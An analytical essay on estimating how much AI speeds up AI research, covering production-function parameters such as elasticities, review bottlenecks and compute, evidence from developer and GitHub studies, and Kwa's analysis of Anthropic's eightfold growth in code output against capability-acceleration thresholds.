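N = K · C^γ

K is the inference compute devoted to research, C is the capability of the model, and N is the resulting number of AI workers, adjusted for quality. Doubling K doubles N. The exponent γ measures how much a more capable model increases N compared with more copies of the old one. At γ = 0.5, quadrupling C increases N as much as doubling K does.

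The numbers depend on how one measures capability. Cunningham and colleagues define C as e raised to the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point multiplies C by about 2.7. They infer a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from older work on trading training compute against inference compute, which makes one index point equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more AI workers on the same chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over that gap, this range of γ implies 11 to about 120 times as many effective AI workers per unit of compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

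To get from AI workers to research output they use a result about spending. A laboratory that spends its budget well will buy each input until the last dollar adds the same amount of research everywhere. The percentage of research added by 1 percent more of an input then equals that input's share of the budget. If S_K is the share spent on inference for AI researchers, one more index point raises research effort by about γ · S_K. (If the laboratory misjudges what its inputs are worth, its spending reveals only its beliefs.)

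Nobody outside the laboratories knows S_K. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that could mean growth from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. If S_K were 5 percent, one index point would add around 1 percent to research effort, far below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from engineers' reported uplift. The engineers may have overstated their uplift, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely. AI may also be worth more to a laboratory than its spending suggests. Modelers therefore can't simply substitute the uplift figure for γ · S_K.

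N also combines the number, speed and quality of AI agents, which a forecaster may need to treat separately. Ten agents working for an hour supply the same AI labor as one agent working for ten hours, but if each step of a project depends on the last, only the single agent can finish it. Such a project would benefit from an agent that runs ten times as fast, but not from nine more agents. The formula also lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. With γ = 0.3, a model ten index points behind another can match it with 20 times the compute. This may be roughly right for a routine search through training settings, but no number of copies will find an error that the model can't recognize.

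### Review time

Many tasks on the AI line still take up review time. Let v be the hours of review that each unit of output needs. The output of the task is then whichever is smaller, what the AI workers produce or what people can review:

r(j) = min[q(j) · n(j), l(j)/v(j)]

Suppose a code change used to take an engineer four hours and now takes 12 minutes of review, an uplift of 20. If the engineer does nothing but review, 20 times as many changes go through as before, and adding more agents only lengthens the queue. Without review, output would grow with the number of agents until something else limited it. Eliminating the remaining 12 minutes can therefore increase output far more than the earlier cut from four hours did, although it saves much less time per change.

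How much review a task needs depends partly on σ. When tasks are strong complements (low σ), one bad result can spoil a whole project, and Jones expects research teams to respond by adding verification tasks. He thinks AI that can check its own work could be critical, because it would reduce the need for costly human checks and let AI take on more tasks.

σ itself appears in more than one place: between tasks, between people and AI within a task, and between research labor and experimental compute. A model needs a value for each, and a value estimated for one says little about the others.

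### What a developer trial can supply

The most important inputs to a workforce model are the number and cost of AI workers, and a developer trial has no equivalent of either. Logging all the compute the agents used wouldn't be enough, because developers choose how many agents to run. They may run more on harder tasks, which would make heavy use appear to slow work down.

An experimenter could randomly assign the number of agents each developer uses, but the developer would still have to direct them and read their output. Once the developer could no longer keep up, more agents would add little. The trial would therefore measure how many agents one person can supervise, but a workforce model needs an estimate of how much research another agent adds when it works unsupervised. Estimating that requires varying inference compute while holding human time fixed, preferably at zero.

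The prices developers pay for AI are also a poor guide to what a laboratory gives up by using its own models for research. A developer pays a subscription or usage fee, which the seller sets for its own commercial reasons. A laboratory that runs its own models gives up other uses of the chips, including experiments, and it gives up more when chips are scarce.

The table sets each parameter beside its nearest counterpart in a developer trial.

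| Parameter | Nearest counterpart in a developer trial |
|---|---|
| Human speed at a task (h) | Uplift on that task |
| Automated share (f) | Partial: the share of pre-AI hours on tasks where the developer's time fell to almost nothing |
| Number of AI workers per unit of inference compute | None |
| Cost of an AI worker (μ) | None |
| Speed of an AI worker | None: the trial times the developer |
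| Quality of AI's unaided work (q) | None: the developer repairs the work before finishing the task |
| Value of capability relative to quantity (γ) | None for AI alone: METR's fixed-task pilot compared two models, but with people using them |
| Review time (v) | Partial: the developer's remaining time on tasks that an agent carried out |
| σ, in each of its places | None: the trial doesn't vary the inputs separately |

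## Three elasticities that are easily confused

A laboratory that brings in AI workers has to ask whether AI can write code in place of an engineer, whether plenty of code can make up for a shortage of good experiments to run, and whether more work of any kind can make up for a shortage of chips. These are the three places where σ enters a model of research, and a chain of production functions keeps them apart:

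coding = F₁(human coders, AI coders)

research labor = F₂(coding, choosing experiments, other activities)

research output = F₃(research labor, experimental compute)

Suppose each experiment takes one day of work to choose and one day to code, so ten researchers complete five experiments a day. The laboratory then gets AI coders that can do everything a human coder can. All ten researchers switch to choosing experiments, and output rises to ten a day. Adding more AI coders wouldn't raise it further, because the researchers can choose only ten experiments a day. Here σ between people and AI within coding is infinite, while σ between coding and choosing experiments is zero. If the chips can run only seven experiments a day, the laboratory completes seven however much labor it adds, so σ between labor and compute is also zero.

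Real laboratories are more flexible. Researchers who are short of chips can design each experiment more carefully or try ideas on smaller models first, which is why Whitfill and Wu think labor might replace compute. Researchers who can't decide which of twenty settings to test can write code that tests all twenty, replacing some of the choosing with coding. The opposite pattern is also possible. An autocomplete tool that works only while somebody types can't replace a coder, even in a laboratory where coding is a very good substitute for careful choice.

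### From a speedup to researcher uplift

The σ between activities determines how much a coding speedup is worth to a researcher. Let β now stand for the share of research time that coding took before AI, and let g be the factor by which AI speeds coding up. Cunningham derives the gain in output for someone who then divides their time again in the best way:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes U = g^β. U is the researcher uplift, provided that a shortage of compute doesn't hold the researcher back. The same calculation gives the new share of time spent on coding, s:

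s/(1−s) = [β/(1−β)] · g^(σ−1)

Suppose coding took half of research time and is now 8 times as fast.

| σ between coding and other activities | Share of time on coding after AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 4.5 |

At σ = 0, the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Work that used to take four hours of each now takes half an hour of coding and four hours of everything else, so an eight-hour day yields 8/4.5 ≈ 1.8 times as much. At σ = 2, the researcher can solve many problems by writing more code, and spends nearly the whole day coding.

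A trial that measures only the eightfold speedup is consistent with every row. This was less of a problem when speedups were small, because σ made little difference to forecasts. If coding takes half of research time and becomes 10 percent faster, output rises by 4.8 percent for σ = 0 and 5.0 percent for σ = 2, according to Cunningham's figures.

The middle column suggests a way to estimate σ. If coding fell from half of the working day to about a quarter while becoming 8 times as fast, σ would be about 0.5. Cunningham points out that the speedup and the time shares before and after AI are enough to calculate σ. The method assumes that people divide their time well and that nothing else changed, for example that employers didn't start to reward the amount of code.

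In the formula for U, β is the share before AI, so using a present-day share gives the wrong uplift. If σ = 0.5, a survey today might find that coding takes 26 percent of research time, and using that figure as β would give an uplift of 1.4 instead of 2.2. If σ = 2, the present-day share would be 89 percent, and using it would give 7.2 instead of 4.5.

Cunningham gives the example of someone who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. If the person also spent five minutes a day on literature reviews before ChatGPT, and produced far less in that time, then σ is 1 and the formula gives an uplift of about 5 percent, even though the person seems to be doing sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day.

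### Why switching AI on and off isn't enough

Time shares give no information about σ between human and AI labor on the same activity. To estimate it, we need to see how the mix of the two changes as AI becomes cheaper or more plentiful, which a trial with AI either on or off doesn't show. For example, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines data on 4,867 developers from three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers access to an early autocomplete assistant. Those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. This is good evidence of the tool's effect, but not of σ, because one group used no AI and the other used as much as it liked on a single set of terms.

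Suppose a trial finds that a task takes four hours without AI and two hours with it, and that agents worked for 20 hours on the task in the AI group. Three quite different descriptions fit this result exactly:

- People and agents are perfect substitutes, and an hour of agent work replaces six minutes of human work.
- People and agents are imperfect substitutes with σ = 2, so that √(human hours) + 0.131 × √(agent hours) = 2.
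- Agents do the whole task, but a person has to spend two hours reviewing the result, however many agents there are.

They disagree about what would happen with more agents.

| Agent hours on the task | Human time if perfect substitutes | Human time if σ = 2 | Human time if review is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| 20 | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 40 | none | 1 h 22 min | 2 h |
| 80 | none | 41 min | 2 h |

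The trial covers only the rows for 0 and 20 agent hours. A larger sample would make the two-hour figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which column is right.

A third group with 40 agent hours would distinguish the three. In practice, an experimenter would want to test many more amounts, since the mix may respond differently when agents are scarce than when they are abundant. The experimenter could randomly assign each task a number of agent hours and a number of human hours, including zero, and then score the results.

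Another design varies the price of an agent hour. If the price halves and people then use twice as many agent hours per hour of their own work, σ is 1. If they use four times as many, σ is 2. The model has to stay the same throughout, and users have to care about the price, which they may not if their employer pays. To learn which tasks people would still choose, Cunningham suggests taking up people's time instead, by making a chatbot slower to answer or making them solve CAPTCHAs for several minutes before a task. Randomly varying the length of a delay applied only to the AI would also show how readily people go back to doing the work themselves.

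Cunningham and colleagues list no estimate of σ between human and AI labor in their tables of existing estimates for models of AI research. They ask laboratories for data on how much extra spending on agents, people and combinations of the two adds to research. Until such data exist, modelers have to assume a value, and they often assume perfect substitution because it simplifies the equations.

### Coding and the later stages of software work

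There is more evidence on σ between activities, mostly from software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who had adopted an AI tool with similar developers from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

The gains shrink from one stage of the work to the next. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) rose by only 30 percent. The release figure excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish releases. Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by 140 percent.

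To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a sequence of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with new effort, such as checking code or deciding what belongs in a release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and effort at the next stage doesn't change, output there is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. They fit the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code, and find that θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25 fit best. Applying the formula five times with these rounded values gives the right-hand column below.

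| Stage | Measured effect of autocomplete | Effect according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) |
| Files | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

The abstract describes 0.25 as the elasticity "between AI and human effort", which makes it easy to confuse with σ between human and AI labor. In the model, it is an elasticity between activities, relating the output of one stage to effort at the next, whether humans or AI supply either one. The model assumes that within a stage, the developer's own work and reviewed AI work are perfect substitutes. The estimate therefore implies that code is of little use without review, but it can't show whether AI could do the reviewing.

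It would also be a mistake to put 0.25 into the formula for U, which lets people move their time to where it is most useful. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed because the version with reallocation has no simple solution. The difference can be large. With θ and β both at one half, σ = 0.5 and an eightfold gain, their formula gives 1.8, whereas U is 2.2. Demirer tells Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that organizations should move resources toward the later stages, which their formula does not allow.

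Interactive agents are a useful test of the estimate. With θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent, but interactive agents alone raised them by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain such gaps by noting that agents also help with files, commits and pull requests, so their effect doesn't have to pass through every stage. That seems plausible, but developers may also have shifted their time to the later stages, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

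Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive, and the figure for releases calls for particular caution. The effect on releases builds up gradually after adoption, which fits a delay between writing code and publishing it. A count of releases also misses any increase in what each one contains, but it includes releases that nobody wants. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026, while the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat.

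A company can also relieve a bottleneck by letting AI do the next stage too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase was company-wide and had other causes. In the preferred estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, AI accounts for a factor of 1.46.

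The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. If every change had needed as much human attention as before, each reviewer would have had to do about twice as much work or let a queue build up. Instead, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

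So coding can require review without requiring people to do it. How well AI reviewed the code is less certain. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and in the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these measures are coarse and can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

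The company's records of AI use can't be used to estimate σ between human and AI labor. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The heaviest users also gained most. But developers chose how much AI to use, and those with more to ship may have used more of it. The models also improved over the same months. The company set no limit on tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, and nobody faced a price that varied, so the rise in spending can't be read as a response to price.

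Both studies support a σ below 1 for AI research between writing code and the work that follows, at least while people still do much of that work. Neither study measures research, where choosing the next experiment matters more than publishing a release. Estimating what a rise in code output implies for researchers requires further assumptions, including how much of the extra code is useful.

### Research labor and experimental compute

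A laboratory that has automated every research activity still needs chips to run its experiments. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), an early study, measured how much computer vision research depended on both people and compute. It used data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021, including the compute each one used, and inferred each research team's skill from its members' publications. The study found that a competitive firm doing deep learning research would rely about five times as heavily on capital, mainly computing, as American science and engineering research does.

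The paper's growth model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets σ to 1. The paper reports that its conclusions also hold for other values of σ between compute and human skill. This is reassuring about the main finding, but it doesn't show which value is correct, because a laboratory can depend heavily on compute at any σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ itself, from how laboratories responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If a laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, then

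ln(compute / labor) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

and σ is the slope of the line. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, so the estimates are for human labor. Applying them to AI researchers requires a further assumption that the two kinds of labor are interchangeable.

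With compute measured in ordinary units of calculation, they estimate σ at 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily. The alternative specification uses the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models, adjusted for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. This gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

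The same history can support both. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same number of researchers while compute becomes half as expensive relative to salaries, and its research compute grows sixfold. Compute per researcher has risen sixfold as its relative price halved, so σ = ln 6 / ln 2, or about 2.6. If the laboratory's training runs have also grown sixfold, a frontier-sized experiment now takes six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much relative to salaries. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher price, so σ measured in experiments is zero.

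The answer depends on whether research on larger models needs larger experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from runs of a fixed size, cheaper compute buys more experiments. If they have to test ideas near the scale at which they will use them, much of the extra compute goes to making experiments larger as models grow. Whitfill and Wu allow for learning from smaller runs, but assume that the advantage of doing so stays constant. AI researchers who were better at predicting large-scale results from small tests would learn more from the same chips.

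The estimate of −0.10 also has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio, one to three, to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments that each company could run is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but it is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and below 1, to 0.89, when they calculate the price of compute differently. If ordinary compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10.

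The disagreement greatly affects forecasts. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could set off explosive progress if σ is above 1 and good ideas don't become scarce too quickly. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits progress, except in the unlikely case that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

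They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, which would be expensive, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but the gain from doubling labor depends so little on σ that few managers could answer precisely enough to estimate it.

They also suggest using AI labor in place of human labor in the experiment. That would make it affordable to increase labor a hundredfold, which is enough for σ to make a clear difference. It would also bring back the question of whether AI can replace people. If a team given a hundred times as much AI labor made little extra progress, the cause might be a shortage of chips, or the agents might be unable to do some part of the research. To tell which, the experimenters would also have to vary the team's compute and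 the hours its human members put in.

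## A worked case: from code output to researcher uplift

An experiment of that kind would be expensive, but laboratories already publish some figures that anyone can analyze. In July 2026, Kwa, who works at METR, analyzed what one of these figures implies about the parameters of AI research. His analysis is the fullest attempt so far to infer such parameters from augmentation data.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021, so Kwa uses 2021 to 2024 as the baseline. The eightfold increase is an average over all code contributors, and the median contributor's increase may have been smaller. Anthropic warns that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.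 Kwa first works out what the increase would mean if the new lines were as useful as the old ones, then considers how wrong that assumption could be.

### From code to research

He starts with the Cobb-Douglas case, in which research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do:

Y = code^β · other work^(1−β)

As before, β is the share of research time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets it to 0.5, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. He also assumes that AI doesn't speed up other work at all. In the Cobb-Douglas case people keep dividing their time as they did before, so the amount of other work stays the same while code grows by a factor of M = 8. The researcher uplift is then

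U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything, without AI.

For other values of σ between coding and other work, researchers change how they divide their time, and the growth in code output is no longer equal to the speedup per hour, g. It also depends on the share of time they now spend on coding, s:

M = g · s/β

When people divide their time to get the most research done, s/β equals g^(σ−1) / U^(σ−1), which gives Kwa's general relation:

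M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Together with the earlier formula for U, this gives two equations in two unknowns, g and U. Kwa solves them for a range of σ values, with M fixed at 8.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
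| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the uplift only moves from 2.75 to 2.91. If Anthropic had instead reported that coding was eight times as fast, the uplift would have ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same values of σ. Kwa therefore recommends measuring code output rather than coding speed. Output also reflects how much time people choose to spend on coding, which is evidence of how much they value more code.

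### Why the answer hardly depends on σ

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* describes two effects that nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so the speedup per hour must be well above 8 to produce eight times the code. But the extra code then adds less to research, because progress is limited by the other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more hours coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code, but each unit of speedup adds more to research.

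Close to σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the combined effect is

change in ln U ≈ β(1−β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ−1)

The squared term reflects the greater value of a given speedup when σ is higher, and −ln M reflects the smaller speedup needed to explain the same output. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is 0.08. So the stability arises because Anthropic's figure happens to be near 7.39. For larger values of M, the same equations give much wider ranges.

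| Growth in code output (M) | U if σ = 0.5 | U if σ = 1 | U if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 30 | 3.54 | 5.48 | 8.47 |

The growth in code output may not stay near 8 for long. Kwa notes that a simple exponential trend would put it above 10 by the end of June 2026. If it reached 30, a modeler would again need to know σ.

The result also depends heavily on β, and no cancellation reduces that dependence. If coding took 30 percent of research time before AI, U would be 8^0.3, or 1.87, and at 70 percent it would be 4.29. At one third it is exactly 2, so Kwa's claim that uplift exceeds 2 holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time, even if every new line is as good as the old ones. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

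### A lower bound on σ

The eightfold figure also rules out some values of σ. At σ = 0, even infinitely fast coding could only double researchers' output. They would have no use for more than twice the code, so code output could not rise eightfold.

At σ = 0.3, it is possible only if Anthropic's researchers code 114 times as fast as before and spend just 3.5 percent of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible. He considers it reasonable to believe that they code less than 23 times as fast per hour and still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding. Those limits are the values at σ = 0.5, so if he is right, σ must be at least 0.5.

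Because code output grew eightfold, the two premises are either both true or both false. Anyone who codes 23 times as fast must have cut their coding time to about a third of what it was. Neither premise is based on a measurement, but Anthropic could check both by recording how its staff spend their time. If they still spend about half of it on coding, σ is close to 1.

The bound is above the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data. Both figures could be right, because the GitHub estimate relates code to later stages of software development and holds effort at those stages fixed. Kwa's researchers can reallocate their time and use code to replace some of their other work.

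### How much of the new code counts

In Kwa's simplest model, with β at 0.5, uplift is below 2 only if the useful growth in code is less than fourfold. The eightfold figure would then have to be at least double the true value. He considers three ways this could happen.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95 percent interval). Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing by it would reduce the growth in code from a factor of 8 to about 4.4, and his simplest model would then give an uplift of 2.1. If researchers spend at least 17 percent of their time coding, the lower bound on σ would also fall, from 0.5 to 0.38.

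Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than about a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise must have another cause. This argument is reasonable, but Kwa concedes that people may let code grow longer if coding becomes so fast that nobody has time to read it.

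The new code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples of these Cadillac tasks at METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES formula already accounts for extra code being worth less, so Kwa would discount further only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts.

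He also gives a way to limit the discount. Suppose a tool would take 25 hours to write by hand but takes one hour with AI. A researcher who chooses to build it presumably thinks it is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4 percent of the value of 25 hours of handwritten core code. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such tools, so the tools should be worth at least 4 percent of the value of core code that takes as long to write by hand.

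This reasoning assumes that people spend their time where it most helps research, but they may write code because it has become fun or convenient. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to write too much but leaves the others. The error could be large. Suppose σ is really 1, so researchers should still spend half their time coding, but they enjoy it and spend 80 percent. With a coding speedup of 5, they produce eight times as much code, while their other work falls to 40 percent of its former level. The true uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8. A modeler who assumed this split was optimal would estimate σ at about 1.9 and uplift at about 2.9, overstating both AI's usefulness and how easily code substitutes for other work.

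AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa models this by treating the two as complements (σ = 0.5) and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If half of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines requires speedups of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Kwa finds that the uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33 as the low-stakes share rises from 30 to 90 percent.

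Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. This part has a small inconsistency because it uses the low-stakes share both as a weight in the value formula and as the share of coding time before AI. If people divided their time optimally, the two can be equal only at 50 percent. Using the correct weights changes the range to about 2.4 to 2.8, so the conclusion still holds.

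Accounting for both uneven speedups and verbosity brings the estimated uplift much closer to 2. With 4.4 times as much code, Kwa's version of the model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. But his assumption that AI doesn't speed up other work is pessimistic. If AI made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, he thinks coding agents alone probably give an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

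Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa lets a single metric change his mind too much. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Neither correction is extreme, and Kwa's data can't rule them out. The estimate is therefore much less certain than the narrow range across σ suggests.

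### From researcher uplift to overall research speedup

A laboratory's pace also depends on its experimental compute, so Kwa converts researcher uplift into overall research speedup with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

overall research speedup = labor^0.55 · compute^0.45

Here labor and compute each stand for the factor by which that input has grown. If experimental compute is unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

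The formula is again Cobb-Douglas, so it assumes a σ of 1 between research labor and compute, though the evidence doesn't establish that value. Greenblatt is also uncertain about the exponents and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labor. Exponents in that range give speedups from 1.4 to 2.1, a far wider range than Kwa's uplift estimate showed when σ between coding and other work varied.

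Greenblatt also distinguishes progress in AI research from overall AI progress. He attributes about a third of overall progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. On that basis, a 1.77-fold speedup in research speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, and doubling the pace of overall progress would need an uplift of about 5.3.

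Anthropic reached a lower figure in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold at AI that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Technical staff reported an average uplift of about 4, but Anthropic estimated that AI was multiplying overall progress by less than 2. It thought doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what staff reported.

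In a formula like Greenblatt's, an uplift of 40 doubles progress only if the exponent on labor is about 0.19. Anthropic didn't publish the calculation behind its estimate, and Redwood Research is very skeptical of the estimate if "uplift" means people working that many times faster. Greenblatt also doubts the reported uplift. His low-confidence guess for researcher uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, well below Kwa's 2.5.

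Anthropic's reported fourfold uplift, Kwa's 2.83 and an overall speedup below 2 can thus be consistent with each other. But an analyst can make almost any pair of figures agree by choosing the exponent, so this consistency doesn't confirm any of the three.

Anthropic also had evidence that didn't depend on such a formula. Progress on its internal index of model ability had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 by the time of Mythos Preview, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person specified.

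Anthropic reached the same finding in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI and described the model as still far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. According to Anthropic, outside testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), one of the testers, wrote that its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

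METR's longer investigation inside Anthropic, described earlier, makes the finding less certain. If AI caused about 80 percent of the 1.9-fold acceleration on the internal index, as METR estimated, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. With Greenblatt's figures, including his allowance for larger training runs, that implies a researcher uplift of about 3.8 in October. But the statistical uncertainty in the 1.9 figure alone allows uplifts from about 2.4 to 8. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks, and that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

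People have drawn different conclusions about the threshold from these results. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. He promised that the company would do its own analysis. Part of the dispute is about wording, since the policy gives a doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, and a factor of 1.7 could also count as dramatic.

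### People and AI within coding

The eightfold figure gives an estimate of researcher uplift and, with more assumptions, a lower bound on σ between coding and other research work. It can't be used to estimate σ between human and AI coders, because the equations contain no quantity of AI labor. The same figures would fit if extra agents raised code output a great deal, or if they hardly raised it because people had to review all the code. A trial that only switches AI on and off has the same limitation.

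Anthropic has also reported more direct evidence on this. Human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, which suggests that extra agents would add little while people have to read their work. The company has since introduced an automated reviewer, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Estimating σ between people and AI would require knowing how much human review each additional agent still needs, which lines of code don't measure.

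An uplift of 2.83 also doesn't give the number of AI workers that a workforce model needs. Kwa's figure describes researchers who work faster, and Redwood Research argues that making people X times faster is worth much more than having X times as many of them. A laboratory without AI would therefore need more than 283 researchers to match the output of 100 researchers with this uplift, and the code count can't show how many more.

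## Can measured uplift bound the share of research AI has taken over?

Uplift doesn't determine the number of AI workers, but it may still put an upper bound on the share of pre-AI research work that AI has taken over. If AI did most of that work by itself, people would need far less time to finish it all, and a study of those tasks would find a large uplift. A small uplift is therefore evidence that AI hasn't taken over much of that work.

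### The upper bound

The argument has three premises:

1. Without AI, the old work takes H hours of human time.
2. AI now does a share f of that work, weighted by those hours, and people spend no time on it.
3. People with AI are no slower at the rest than they were before.

The old work now takes at most (1 − f)H hours of human time. If U stands for the uplift on old tasks, then

U ≥ 1/(1 − f), so f ≤ 1 − 1/U

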